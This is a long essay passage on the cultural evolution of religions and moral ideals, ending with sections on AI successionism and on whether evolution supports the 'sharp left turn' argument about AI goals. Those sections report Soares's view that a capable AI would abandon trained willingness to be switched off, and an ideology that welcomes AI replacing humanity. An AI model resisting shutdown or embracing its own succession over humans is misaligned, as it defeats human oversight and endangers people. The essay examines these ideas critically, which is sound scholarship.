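Norenzayan, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *The cultural evolution of prosocial religions*, apply group selection to the religions that spread over the last 10 to 12 millennia, as people began to cooperate with strangers on a large scale. They argue that each development helped the other. People in a small band can watch one another, but a city trader who will never meet a customer again may still be honest if he believes that a god sees him. Societies with such gods would then trade more, fight better and spread their religion. Slingerland, Henrich and Norenzayan (2013), in *The Evolution of Prosocial Religions*, describe five mechanisms of this kind. Besides belief in watchful gods, they include extravagant displays of faith and the treatment of fellow believers as kin. Pinker treats similar talk of brotherhood as manipulation, which is compatible with their description.

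The theory predicts that thinking about gods makes people behave better towards strangers. Norenzayan and Shariff reported in *The origin and evolution of religious prosociality* (2008) that experimental reminders of religion reduced cheating and increased generosity between anonymous people. The effect may be fragile, because Gomes and McCullough (2015) repeated one of the best-known experiments with a much larger sample and found no effect on how much money people gave away. Benjamin Purzycki and colleagues (2016) asked 591 people in eight communities around the world to divide coins in private. People who thought their god knew more and punished more were fairer to distant strangers of the same religion. This fits the theory well, but fair-minded people may also be more inclined to imagine a strict god.

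Religions sometimes compete by means other than getting their members to cooperate. Richerson and colleagues cite research finding that differences in birth rates explained more than conversions did about which Protestant churches grew in the twentieth-century United States. Evangelical churches gained on the Catholic Church in Latin America mainly through missionary work. Large families help a religion compete through births but not necessarily for converts.

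### Which came first, moral gods or large societies?

If belief in watchful gods helped societies grow, it should appear before societies become very large. Harvey Whitehouse, Turchin and colleagues tested this in *Nature* in 2019 with Seshat, a databank that records features of past societies. They compared 414 societies from 30 regions over 10,000 years, using 51 measures of social complexity, such as population and levels of government. They reported that moralizing gods, which punish people for wronging one another, tended to appear only after societies had passed about a million people. Rituals that standardized religion across large populations generally came earlier.

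In a 2021 reply in *Nature*, Bret Beheim and colleagues pointed out that 61 per cent of the entries on moralizing gods were missing, mostly for smaller societies, and that the original analysis had counted each gap as evidence that a society had no such gods. When Beheim's team left these entries out, or estimated them by standard statistical methods, the result reversed and moralizing gods preceded the rises in complexity.

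The missing entries matter because people without writing leave little evidence of what they thought their gods cared about. The first record of a moralizing god may therefore show when writing arrived rather than when the belief began. The missing entries also limit the corrected analysis, because hardly any of the remaining entries documented the absence of moralizing gods, which makes them a poor basis for dating when such gods first appeared.

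The original team retracted the paper in July 2021 but maintained that its main conclusion was right. In two later papers in *Religion, Brain & Behavior*, the researchers used new, more detailed codings of belief in supernatural punishment and again found that such beliefs had not driven the growth of complex societies. Warfare between groups, supported by productive farming and herding, seemed to have driven both the beliefs and the growth. If this is correct, competition between groups did shape religion, even though moralizing gods did not make large societies possible. However, the new analyses use the same databank, and better coding cannot recover unrecorded beliefs.

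Other researchers have reached different conclusions, partly because they define the beliefs differently. Joseph Watts and colleagues (2015) reconstructed the history of 96 Austronesian cultures from their language family tree. Belief in punishment by spirits of any kind tended to come before political complexity, while belief in a single high god concerned with morality did not. Aaron Lightner and colleagues later argued, in *Moralistic supernatural punishment is probably not associated with social complexity*, that small societies also believe in spirits that punish immoral behavior. If such beliefs were already widespread, large societies did not have to invent them, but that leaves open why some versions became world religions.

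Competition between groups does not fully explain which parts of a religion spread. Carlos Santana and colleagues (2016) point out that people who adopt a more successful group's religion usually take only parts of it and mix them with their own. The group's success may explain why they borrowed from its religion, but not why they adopted some parts, such as its saints, and left out others, such as its fasts.

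### Prosperity and mutual policing

*Increased affluence explains the emergence of ascetic wisdoms and moralizing religions* (Baumard et al., 2015) offers an explanation that does not depend on competition between groups. Between about 500 and 300 BCE, teachers in China, the Ganges valley and the eastern Mediterranean all began to recommend self-discipline and detachment from worldly success. Baumard and colleagues estimate that these regions had recently become unusually rich, with the average person using over 20,000 kilocalories of energy a day in food, fuel and other forms. In their models, prosperity explained the timing better than population or political complexity did. They suggest that people who feel secure become more patient and more interested in self-control, and so find ascetic teachings attractive.

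This account predicts that ascetic religions begin in rich places among comfortable people, however large or warlike their state is. It explains renunciation better than group competition does, since a community at war would seem to need sons more than hermits. But the evidence is thin, because it covers only three regions and relies on rough estimates of ancient energy use. Egyptians expected a moral judgement after death about a thousand years earlier, so prosperity may help to explain asceticism without explaining moral religion in general. Prosperity also doesn't easily explain later recruits, such as the Tibetan boys whose parents were too poor to keep them.

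In *Supernatural punishment beliefs as cognitively compelling tools of social control*, Léo Fitouchi and Manvir Singh (2022) start from what people want from their neighbours. A farmer who fears thieves has a reason to say that spirits make thieves ill, even if he is not sure that they do. His neighbours have the same reason to say it to him. People find the idea easy to accept because illness seems to need an explanation and ignoring a threat is risky. In a longer paper with Baumard and Jean-Baptiste André, they describe prosocial religion as a technology of mutual policing. Their account is one of several theories in which people shape culture to suit their own aims.

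On this view, punishing gods should appear wherever people depend on others they cannot watch, including in small societies, which is consistent with Lightner's result. The gods should punish whatever their promoters want to prevent, such as theft or disobedience to a chief who wants tribute. People should lose interest in such gods once they trust courts or one another. Norenzayan also expects religion to decline when secular institutions take over its functions, so secularisation does not distinguish the theories. A better test would be whether such beliefs persist in communities where they do not improve behaviour. Fitouchi and Singh think they can, because people only have to believe that the threat works on others. If group competition sustains the beliefs, those communities should eventually lose out to rival groups.

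The theories could also all be partly right. People may invent a punishing god to control their neighbours, while success in war or trade determines whose god spreads.

### Sacrifice and sincere belief

None of this yet explains why a monk believes his religion's doctrine. The benefit to his community doesn't give him a reason to think it true, and a farmer could threaten his neighbours with spirits while privately doubting that spirits exist. Prosperity may make restraint appealing, but a person can live simply without expecting to be reborn.

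The anthropologist Joseph Henrich (2009) proposed a mechanism that applies more directly to sincere belief. Since people can lie, a learner does well to discount what others say unless they also act in ways that would make little sense if they did not believe it. Henrich calls such acts credibility-enhancing displays. Someone who says a mushroom is safe and then eats it is more convincing than someone who only recommends it. A preacher who gives away his property persuades listeners that he means what he says. Some of them come to believe it too and make sacrifices of their own, which persuade others. In Henrich's model, a belief and the sacrifices that express it can sustain each other even if they do not benefit the believers. Different groups can then settle on different combinations of belief and practice, and competition between groups can favour the combinations that help the group.

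Some evidence supports the psychological part. Jonathan Lanman and Michael Buhrmester (2017) found that Americans who remembered their carers acting on their religion, for instance by making sacrifices, were more likely to believe in God, after allowing for how much the carers had emphasised religion in other ways. But believers may remember their childhoods differently from atheists, and carers who act on their faith may differ in other respects.

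Communes can be used to test whether groups last longer when they demand sacrifices from their members. In *Cooperation and Commune Longevity* (2003), Richard Sosis and Eric Bressler studied 83 nineteenth-century American communes, 30 religious and 53 secular. Richerson and colleagues give the number as more than 800, apparently by mistake. Sosis and Bressler counted the demands each commune made, such as giving up alcohol, meat or contact with outsiders. Religious communes generally lasted longer than secular ones, and religious communes that made more demands lasted longer than those that made fewer. Among secular communes, the number of demands made no clear difference.

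If hardship helped only by keeping out people who wanted an easy life, it should have worked in secular communes as well. A fast may strengthen commitment only when members think it is sacred, because members can argue about whether a secular rule, such as a ban on coffee, is useful. The causation could also run the other way, since a commune that survived for decades had more time to add rules and leave records of them. The study measured survival, which is only part of cultural group selection, since a commune can last a century without founding another or persuading anyone to copy it.

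Displays also do not fully explain recruitment. They are evidence that a leader believes what he teaches, but he may still be wrong. The Shakers' sacrifices were about as extreme as displays get, and their recruitment still collapsed.

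## How much comes from individual reflection?

Listeners who are sure that a preacher is sincere can still ask whether he is right. Some very demanding ideals began with people who questioned what their neighbours took for granted. If such reasoning is common, copying and competition between groups explain less of people's goals.

### From shared feelings to demanding ideals

Around 1785 the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham wrote an essay arguing that the law should not punish sex between men. English courts could hang men for it, and Bentham never published the essay. He had asked what harm the act did and found none that could justify the penalty. In a book of 1789 he argued that how we treat animals should depend on whether they can suffer. He probably did not copy either view from those around him, although he started from a dislike of suffering that nearly everyone shares.

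Peter Singer's book *The Expanding Circle* (1981) explains why reasoning might lead people to care about those outside their own group. A man who wants his neighbours to accept what he does has to offer reasons they could accept, so he can't just say "it's good for me". He has to appeal to a rule, such as "nobody should hurt others without cause". But that rule seems to cover foreigners, and perhaps animals, and he will struggle to say why it should apply only to his village. Natural selection may have favoured reasoning because it helped people deal with their neighbours, but reasoning can also lead them to conclusions that go well beyond that use.

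Ngo (2023), in *Value systematization*, describes the mechanism more exactly. In value systematization, an agent comes to treat its existing values as special cases of simpler and broader ones. Ngo's clearest example is utilitarianism, the view that people should do whatever produces the most welfare. A future utilitarian starts with ordinary, separate values, such as keeping promises, looking after the sick and being kind to dogs. She notices that most of them protect somebody's welfare, and begins to value promises because keeping them generally makes people better off. She may then see nothing wrong with breaking a promise when that would help everyone concerned.

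Ngo compares this to physics, where general relativity treats Newton's mechanics as a special case. Just as a simpler theory has to fit the data, a simpler value has to preserve enough of what the person already cares about. Ngo calls this constraint conservatism. Utilitarians sacrifice much of it. In a standard example, they have to explain why a surgeon should not kill one healthy patient and use his organs to save five others. Ngo thinks their view attracts mainly people who care far more about simplicity than about conservatism. Most people stop simplifying their values earlier, perhaps after extending concern for their family to strangers. A monk who reasons his way to his vow may go further, if he decides that a wife and children would limit his compassion to a few people.

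Thinkers in unconnected societies have sometimes arrived at similar ideals, as we would expect if reasoning leads to those ideals. In China in the fifth century BCE, Mozi taught that people should care about other families and states as they do about their own, and he judged customs by whether they benefited everyone. Bentham held a similar view more than two thousand years later and was not influenced by him. But Mozi counted a larger population as a benefit, while Bentham reduced benefit to pleasure and the absence of pain. Similar circumstances, such as growing prosperity, might also make similar ideals attractive without anyone reasoning well. And Mozi's followers, who had been an organised movement for about two centuries, disappeared soon after China's unification in 221 BCE, even though their arguments had not become any worse.

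Ngo thinks the urge to systematize is strongest in morality and weak elsewhere, since people rarely want a theory that unifies their tastes in food. It may be strongest among people whose education taught them to look for general laws. Values can also become narrower. Someone who sets out to do good in general may end up caring mainly about one cause, and a novice monk moved by the world's suffering may care mostly about his monastery after thirty years.

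### How many people leave the religion they grew up in?

Religion in the United States is a reasonable place to look for the effects of individual reflection, because Americans are free to change their faith and hear from many rival ones. *Why Do Some Americans Leave Their Religion While Others Stay?* (Alper, Tevington and colleagues, 2025), a Pew Research Center report, found that 56 per cent of American adults still identify with their childhood religion, 35 per cent have changed, and 9 per cent grew up without a religion and still have none. The 35 per cent excludes people who only moved between Protestant denominations, such as from Methodist to Baptist.

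Upbringing strongly predicts adult religion. Seventy per cent of Americans raised as Protestants are Protestants today, while the report's figures imply that only about 15 per cent of those raised otherwise are. Among people from highly religious homes, 82 per cent have kept their childhood religion, compared with 47 per cent of those from the least religious homes.

Still, a third of adults have changed, which is a lot of people. Among those who left a childhood religion, 46 per cent said that no longer believing its teachings was an extremely or very important reason. Thirty-eight per cent said the same about the religion not being important in their lives, and 38 per cent about gradually drifting away. About 30 per cent of all adults have left a childhood religion, so roughly 14 per cent of all adults left one and gave loss of belief as a major reason.

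That 14 per cent is a loose estimate of how many people left their religion because of their own reasoning. It is too high if some drifted away first and found their reasons later, and too low if it misses people who left over something else they had thought hard about, such as the religion's teachings on political issues. It also leaves out everyone who examined their religion and decided to stay. Of those who stayed, 64 per cent gave belief in its teachings as an important reason. But Protestants and Catholics both give this reason, though their teachings partly contradict each other, and most of them believe what their parents believed. They may be sincere without having compared the alternatives.

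According to Alper and colleagues, 85 per cent of people who switched had done so by the age of 30, and 46 per cent did so as children or teenagers. People often begin to think for themselves at that age, but they also leave home and make new friends, so the timing does little to show how much of the change comes from individual reflection.

Comparing countries is more informative. *Around the World, Many People Are Leaving Their Childhood Religions* (Lesage, Starr and Miner, 2025) used surveys from 36 countries. In the Netherlands, 47 per cent of people raised as Christians no longer identify as Christian, compared with 5 per cent in Poland and 2 per cent in Hungary. The arguments against Christianity are no weaker in Hungary than in the Netherlands, so something about the two societies must affect how often people hear them, how seriously they take them, or what they lose by acting on them.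 In 12 of the countries, people with more education were more likely to have left their childhood religion. This could be because they had thought more about religion or because they had met more people without one.

Religious identity is only a rough guide to goals, though, because people can identify with a religion and ignore its commandments, or stop identifying with it and still live by them.

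### Does argument change what people do?

The behavior of professional ethicists gives some reason for pessimism. Philosophy professors are much more likely than other professors to say that eating meat is morally bad, but they report eating it about as often. *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2020) tested whether students respond differently to the arguments against eating meat. Singer, who wrote *The Expanding Circle*, and Cokelet expected students to buy less meat after studying them. Schwitzgebel, who had studied the ethicists, expected no detectable change.

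Researchers ran an experiment in four large philosophy courses at the University of California, Riverside, with 1,332 students. About half of the discussion groups read an article against eating factory-farmed meat and debated it for 50 minutes, while the others did the same with an article on giving to charity. The researchers obtained 13,642 receipts from campus restaurants for 495 of the students. Among purchases of at least $4.99, the share containing meat fell from 52 to 45 per cent in the meat groups and stayed at 52 per cent in the charity groups. In a later questionnaire, 43 per cent of students in the meat groups agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29 per cent in the charity groups. The researchers also gave out meal vouchers to measure food choices, but few students used them, and the voucher data showed no detectable effect.

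The students in the first study may have been responding to something other than the argument. Vegetarians led all of the discussion groups on meat, and some told the students what they ate. The students could also watch an optional film with footage from factory farms. *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2023) reports a second study, in which the discussion leaders had a variety of diets and only half of the groups were shown the film. The share of larger purchases that included meat again fell, from 51 to 42 per cent. Agreement that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical rose from 37 to 54 per cent, with no difference between students who saw the film and those who didn't, although the film may have had some extra effect on purchases. The evidence on purchases is weaker than in the first study because the receipts covered only 113 students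 and the comparison group was 226 students who had not taken the courses.

In both studies, purchases changed more than one would expect if only the newly persuaded students had changed their diets. In the first, the gap in opinion was 14 percentage points. If those students had previously bought meat as often as everyone else, they accounted for about 7 of the 52 points, so they would have had to give up meat almost completely to produce the whole fall. The second study gives nearly the same result. It is more likely that many students who already disapproved of factory farming began to act on that view, or that some who were not persuaded felt awkward about ordering a burger.

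Some of the students' pledges suggest social pressure. At the end of class in the second study, 39 per cent anonymously promised to avoid factory-farmed meat for a day. According to Faunalytics' *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, a summary of the research, the share ranged from none to 81 per cent across groups. All the groups had read the same article, so the people in the room probably explain some of this wide variation.

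The effects may also fade. In a similar experiment by Andrew Jalil and colleagues at Occidental College, students heard about the climate and health effects of meat. The share of their meals containing meat fell from about 58 to 54 per cent, then slowly returned to its old level by the end of the year.

So argument can change behaviour, but it did so only a little in these experiments. The researchers had also chosen a favourable case, since many students had no firm view about meat and could act on a change of mind at lunch. It would be much harder to show that a class had led anyone to take a vow of poverty. The students may have judged the argument for themselves, but they learned it from an article and a teacher.

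### How Britain turned against the slave trade

The campaign against the slave trade lasted long enough for historians to trace its reasoning separately from the organisation that spread it. In 1688, four settlers in Germantown, near Philadelphia, wrote to their Quaker meeting against slavery. They argued that people should treat others as they would wish to be treated, regardless of descent or colour. This is value systematization, because they took a rule that every Christian accepted and applied it without exception. The local meeting passed the letter to higher meetings, and the yearly meeting at Burlington, New Jersey, declined to act on it.

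For the next seventy years, many prominent Quakers in Pennsylvania owned slaves. Quakers expelled Benjamin Lay, who denounced slaveholders at their meetings and in print. Another Quaker, John Woolman, was a young shop assistant in 1742 when his employer told him to write a bill of sale for an enslaved woman. He wrote it but said he thought slaveholding was inconsistent with Christianity, and he later refused to write such documents. He spent much of his life visiting slaveholders to reason with them privately. In 1758, the yearly meeting, this time in Philadelphia, acted against members who bought and sold slaves, and in 1776 it decided to expel those who kept them.

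The argument had hardly changed since 1688, so it does not explain the delay. But the Quakers' political position had changed. Many had been driven out of government in the 1750s because they would not support the war on the Pennsylvania frontier. Reformers told them that God was punishing them for their worldliness, and took the opportunity to tighten discipline. Woolman had persuaded people one at a time, but after 1758 Quakers who ignored him had to answer to the Quaker organization.

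The idea reached other British campaigners partly through Quaker books. In 1785 Thomas Clarkson, a student at Cambridge, entered a Latin essay competition on whether it was lawful to enslave people against their will. The university's vice-chancellor, who had set the question, already opposed the slave trade, and Clarkson took much of his information from a book by the Quaker Anthony Benezet. Clarkson had entered to win, but on his way back to London afterwards it struck him that if the essay was true, somebody ought to end the trade. He spent most of the next sixty years working against slavery. This is a clear case of a person changing his life because of an argument, but other people had done a great deal to put that argument in front of him.

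Nine of the twelve men who founded the London abolition committee in 1787 were Quakers. They had money, printers, and contacts in towns across the country. In 1792 Parliament received 519 petitions with about 390,000 signatures. Britain had only about 20,000 Quakers, and their numbers were falling, so abolitionism was spreading to non-Quaker families and congregations. Clarkson estimated that hundreds of thousands of people also gave up sugar grown by slaves.

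Politics then held the campaign back for years. The House of Commons voted in 1792 to end the trade gradually, but the House of Lords delayed, and war with revolutionary France made any popular movement look dangerous. In 1806 the lawyer James Stephen helped abolitionists get around this with a bill that Parliament could pass as a war measure, banning British ships from supplying slaves to enemy and foreign colonies. The ban ended a large part of the trade, and Parliament abolished the rest of it in 1807.

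Historians disagree about how much the moral argument mattered. Eric Williams argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that Britain gave up the slave trade when its Caribbean colonies were in economic decline. Seymour Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977) that the trade was still valuable and growing. Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape later estimated that the campaign against the trade cost Britain about 1.8 per cent of its national income a year for sixty years, which is hard to explain by economic interest. Christopher Brown's *Moral Capital* (2006) points out that many Britons disliked slavery long before they did anything about it. In his account, the American War of Independence prompted them to act, because each side accused the other of hypocrisy over liberty and opposing slavery became a way to show national virtue.

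The 1688 letter suggests that a few people could reach the ideal by reasoning, but that it could have remained a curiosity without organisation and political opportunity. The Dutch had a slave trade, a Protestant church and plenty of books, but no comparable popular movement. Organisation alone does not explain why campaigners chose this cause, though, since the sugar merchants were organised too.

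### Keeping what seems to work

Reflection and selection can be hard to separate, even in principle. In *Subjective selection and the evolution of complex culture*, Singh (2022) argues that people keep and pass on the cultural variants they think serve their goals, a process he calls subjective selection. Over generations, it produces spears that fly well and rituals that seem to work.

People who reflect on a practice choose what seems to work, and they can be wrong. *Beyond social learning* (Singh, Acerbi and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of baseball scouts, who for years judged players by traits that were easy to see and undervalued others that helped win games. People also tend to feel that acting on an object will affect whatever that object resembles, so they can easily believe that a doll can harm a rival. A healer may therefore spend decades sincerely and intelligently refining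 a ritual that never cures anyone.

Suppose a monk tries several ways of praying, keeps the one that best calms him, and teaches it to novices who do the same. His judgement is a kind of reflection, and the spread of the prayer is cultural selection, but both descriptions apply to the same events. The Price equation cannot separate the two because it leaves out why people prefer one variant to another.

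Subjective selection explains people's means better than their ends. The monk can judge a prayer by whether it calms him, but he can judge the vow only by whether it serves some further goal. That goal may be a genetically evolved one, such as winning others' respect, or one he learned from his religion, such as escaping rebirth. *Subjective selection needs socially transmitted goals and culturally evolving problems*, a commentary on Singh's later work, makes this objection, arguing that people construct goals culturally and pass them on. Value systematization, by contrast, changes the ends themselves.

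### Learned tools

The psychologist Cecilia Heyes thinks that even the ability to reflect is partly cultural. In *Cognitive Gadgets* (2018) she argues that genes give people good memories, powerful general learning and an interest in faces and voices, but that people learn many distinctively human ways of thinking from one another. Reading is the easiest example to accept. Practised readers have a brain area specialised for recognising words, but writing is only about 5,000 years old, too recent for natural selection to have produced that specialisation. Heyes extends the argument to imitation, language and understanding other minds, and, with several colleagues, to people's ability to think about their own thinking.

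Some evidence supports Heyes. Deaf adults in Nicaragua who had learned an early form of the country's new sign language, which had few signs for mental states, did poorly on tests of whether they understood that others could hold false beliefs. They improved after learning such signs. In the 1930s, the psychologist Alexander Luria told unschooled farmers in Uzbekistan that all bears in the far north are white, and asked what colour the bears were in a particular northern place. Many replied that they had never been there. People with a little schooling answered at once. The farmers reasoned well about things they knew, but drawing conclusions from a stated principle, as Bentham did, seems to be a learned habit. Heyes's account of mindreading remains disputed, because other researchers think infants understand some of what others believe before they can talk.

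Heyes could be right without culture determining what people conclude. Children learn arithmetic at school, but the school does not determine what 17 times 23 equals. The comparison is weaker for ethics, which has no agreed way to check answers, and where a style of argument could spread because it wins debates.

Richard Dawkins, who coined the word "meme", ended the original edition of *The Selfish Gene* (1976) by claiming that people can rebel against both their genes and their memes. In *The Robot's Rebellion* (2004), the psychologist Keith Stanovich tried to explain how. Contraception is a simple rebellion against genes, since people get the pleasure of sex without the offspring. Rebelling against memes is harder, because people have to judge some learned ideas by using others. Stanovich compares this to repairing a ship at sea, where the sailors can eventually replace any plank but have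 to stand on other planks while they do it.

He also offers some rules for choosing memes. People should avoid those that physically harm them, accept only true beliefs, avoid desires that would prevent them from adopting other goals later, and distrust any idea that resists evaluation. A lifelong vow taken at twenty conflicts with the third rule, and a doctrine that treats doubt as a sin conflicts with the fourth. The rules are themselves cultural variants, and a devout monk would reject some of them. Still, they show how a person can use one part of a culture against another, as the Germantown settlers used the golden rule against slavery.

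### The idea that AI should replace us

AI successionism is a new ideology which holds that AI replacing humanity would be good, or at least nothing to resist. It offers a chance to compare the explanations while it is still spreading. Kulveit (2025), in *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, explains its appeal without assessing whether it is true.

Kulveit's explanation starts from an inner conflict among people who build AI. Many of them know the argument that it could destroy humanity, and they also want to think of themselves as good. They have grown up believing that technology makes life better. It is sad to think that machines may make them obsolete, and worse to think of extinction. An idea that relieves this tension is attractive, and Kulveit thinks cultural evolution will keep recombining existing ideas until it produces one. Successionists can draw on contempt for human cruelty,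 the moral case against discriminating between kinds of mind, the image of AI systems as our children, and claims that history is moving this way whatever we do. An engineer who accepts the resulting view can believe that she is a hero, that she is on the winning side, and that the future will be good.

One commenter objected that most people who hold successionist views reached them largely by thinking about value, consciousness and the future, and that explaining a belief by its appeal could discredit almost any belief. Fear of AI catastrophe, for example, might appeal to people because it makes them feel they know an important secret. Kulveit replied that these questions are so hard that clever people can find profound-sounding reasons for nearly any answer, and that almost no philosophers endorse the kinds of successionism he describes. His reply gives a fair reason to doubt the arguments,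 but it depends on judging how good they are, which he had set out to avoid.

Kulveit mentions other ways to relieve the tension, such as believing that the risk is small or that it is better if responsible people build AI first. The wish for relief therefore cannot explain on its own why someone becomes a successionist instead of adopting one of these more popular views. That may well depend on which arguments the person has met and how convincing they seemed.

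Kulveit's account can be tested, though nobody seems to have collected the data. He expects the tension to be strongest among people closest to AI development. If he is right, engineers at AI companies should be more drawn to successionism than equally well-informed people who have no stake in the work, and some should lose interest after they leave. If people are drawn to it mainly by the arguments, a philosopher with no connection to the industry should be about as likely as an engineer to accept them, and a good rebuttal should change an engineer's mind while she still has the job.

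### Where an ideal comes from, why it spreads and why people keep it

Judging by the cases above, reflection probably matters most at the origin of an ideal. Bentham, Woolman and the Germantown settlers used inherited ideas but drew conclusions their neighbours had not. Whether an ideal spreads depends much more on teachers, institutions and luck, as Mozi's followers found, although an argument that survives scrutiny may help. Endorsement, meaning whether a person would still accept an ideal after thinking about it, is the hardest to measure. Most people seem to keep the ideals they grew up with, and surveys do not show how many have examined them.

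Researchers could distinguish reflection from copying better by observing when people change their minds than by asking for their reasons. They could give some believers a strong objection without changing their friends or surroundings, and follow others who move to a new community but hear no new arguments. If the move changes more minds, copying probably has the larger influence. Following teenagers for several years could show whether doubts usually come before or after they make new friends.

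Another clue is what people adopt along with an ideal. A novice who copies his abbot tends to adopt the abbot's whole way of life, but someone who accepts an argument has a reason to adopt only what it supports. The Britons who signed petitions against the slave trade did not start wearing plain Quaker clothes or worshipping in silence, which suggests that admiration for Quakers was not their only motive.

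We would expect people who have thought an ideal through to apply it even where their group does not. Benjamin Lay refused to eat meat and made his own clothes so that he would not benefit from slave labour. Few of his fellow Quakers went that far, so he could not have learned this by copying the majority. It is harder to tell whether a monk has thought his vow through, because his order has already decided most of what the vow requires. We would have to see what he does when his abbot's instructions conflict with his principles.

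## Does a second optimizer weaken the comparison between evolution and AI training?

Culture has probably shaped many of the human ideals that depart furthest from genetic fitness, but people who cite human goals as a warning about AI often treat those goals as if natural selection alone produced them.

### The analogy as its authors put it

In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute starts with the apes that humans descend from, which ate because they were hungry and mated because it felt good. They could not reason about genetic fitness. Humans can, yet they invented condoms and would fight anyone who told them to stop enjoying food and calculate their fitness instead. Soares expects an AI's good behaviour to break down in a similar way once its abilities extend far beyond its training, and he calls this the "sharp left turn".

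Soares expects abilities to carry over better than goals because learners can pick up the same lessons about thinking accurately from many different tasks. Very different learners should therefore develop similar skills, but they have no comparable reason to develop the same goal. If developers train an AI not to convince itself that bad outcomes are unlikely, and also to let them switch it off, Soares expects the first lesson to survive as the AI becomes more capable, because it helps with almost any goal. He expects the second to fail, because an AI can't achieve much once someone has switched it off.

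Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky repeat the analogy in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose fourth chapter is titled "You Don't Get What You Train For". According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, they use evolution to warn against assuming that selecting AIs for friendly responses will produce friendly AIs. They think predicting what a trained AI will want is as hard as it would have been to predict from natural selection that people would enjoy ice cream. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, quote Soares and Yudkowsky's conclusion that an AI's mature preferences are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own, no matter how it was trained."

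The human case is enough to show that a selection process *can* produce an agent with a goal other than the one it was selected for. Because it is only one species, it is weaker evidence that such processes *tend* to do this, and it could hardly establish that AI training almost always will. The online essay *The Evolution Argument Sucks* accepts only the claim that it can happen. Culture matters most to the claim about what such processes tend to do.

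### The cultural objection in steps

Soares mentions one reply about culture, which is that culture gave humans their power over other animals, and he declines to argue with it. That reply is about abilities. A similar objection about goals goes like this:

1. Cultural selection produced many of the goals that depart most clearly from inclusive fitness.
2. It would probably have produced them whether or not a single process of selection tends to misfire.
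3. Those goals therefore tell us little about whether a single process tends to misfire.
4. Training an AI is a single process.
5. Human goals therefore tell us little about what AI training will produce.

Step 1 is true of only some goals. It fits the celibacy of the Shakers and part of the fall in family size, but a few people seem to have reasoned their way to demanding ideals, and people like honey without a tradition teaching them to.

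Step 2 determines how much evidence is lost. Some invented numbers show how. Suppose we begin undecided, at 50 per cent, about whether a single process tends to misfire, meaning that it tends to produce agents whose goals differ from what it selects for. Non-fitness goals are 90 per cent likely if it does and 30 per cent likely if it doesn't. Seeing such goals should then raise our estimate to

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.3} = 0.75$$

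Suppose that culture alone would produce non-fitness goals with probability 0.8, whether or not a single process tends to misfire. Such goals are missing only if natural selection and culture both fail to produce them. Their probability is therefore $1 - 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.98$ if a single process tends to misfire and $1 - 0.7 \times 0.2 = 0.86$ if it doesn't. The goals are likely either way, so observing them raises our estimate that a single process tends to misfire only to $0.98/(0.98+0.86)$, or about 53 per cent.

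The objection removes a reason for worry, but it does not suggest that AI training is safe. It leaves people about as worried as they were before considering the human case. Someone who was already 80 per cent confident that single processes misfire, perhaps because of experiments on AI systems, would be about 82 per cent confident after considering it.

### Learning within a lifetime

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, explains why culture makes the human case unusual. Natural selection changes the genes for a learning process, each animal learns for a lifetime, and most of what it learned disappears when it dies. If a brain makes two updates a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while natural selection takes one step. Once people could pass on even a ten-thousandth of what they learned, culture would have advanced about 100,000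 times as fast as genes.

The numbers are guesses meant to convey scale. Perreault found a much smaller difference when he compared artefacts with animal bodies, but he measured physical dimensions, not accumulated knowledge. Pope's conclusion depends less on the exact ratio than on the two levels of learning. He argues that no sensible developer would run billions of learning steps inside each step of an outer process and then delete the learner. AI training usually adjusts the network itself by gradient descent, which changes its internal numbers a little at a time to reduce its errors.

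Natural selection shaped people's values indirectly, through what they find rewarding and how they learn. Pope therefore thinks that the way people acquire values during their lives is much better evidence about AI than the way the species evolved. There are also billions of people to study, whereas humans evolved only once. In weighing his evidence about how an AI's values would relate to its training, he once gave roughly 60 per cent of the weight to human learning and 4 per cent to human evolution. He later said he had shifted a lot of weight towards results from machine learning.

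On this view, culture is part of a person's training data. A boy who grows up in a monastery and comes to value prayer has learned what those around him taught. Barnett and colleagues, who share Pope's view of gradient descent, argue that "You do get what you train for." They give the example of a culture where everyone thinks lending money at interest is immoral, and say we can predict with high reliability that a child raised there will think so too.

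Their example is easy because nobody in that culture disagrees and the child never hears the case for charging interest. Orphans raised by the Shakers, by contrast, could see another way of life outside, and evidently too few stayed to sustain the sect. Pope also doesn't claim that people end up wanting whatever their learning process rewards. Most people would refuse to press a button that gave them the greatest possible reward if it also killed someone they loved.

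That refusal doesn't depend on a second optimizer, so it is useful evidence that a learner's goals can differ from its reward even within one lifetime. But the difference is milder than the kind Soares fears. Someone who grew up loving dogs is unlikely to want a world without dogs, however powerful they become. If AI systems learn in a similar way, we should expect their goals to resemble what developers rewarded without matching it exactly.

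Pope also denies that people were "trained" on the savannah and then "deployed" in cities. A modern child learns from modern surroundings, so Pope compares ancestral and modern humans to two training runs of the same system on different data. This weakens the analogy for learned goals such as a career, but less so for the taste for sweetness, which children have before anyone teaches them.

### A second search

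Jan Kulveit replied to Pope in 2023. He doubts that evolution had left lifetime learning unused until humans appeared. Many animals teach their young or learn by imitation. In two areas of the monkey cortex, about a tenth of the neurons respond both when a monkey acts and when it watches another perform the same action, which suggests that its brain devotes a lot of capacity to copying. If animals could already copy one another, passing more learning between generations doesn't obviously explain the jump in human capabilities.

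Kulveit proposes instead that cultural variants began to spread through human brains faster than they died out, just as a celibate order grows when each member brings in more than one recruit. This started a second evolutionary search, which was much faster than the genetic one, ran on many brains in parallel, and continued when any one of them died. Kulveit calls it "misaligned" because it selected for something other than genetic fitness. He accepts that natural selection relates to a brain roughly as a training process relates to its product, but thinks a brain relates to its culture very differently. No single brain trains a culture, which forms across thousands of people and outlives them.

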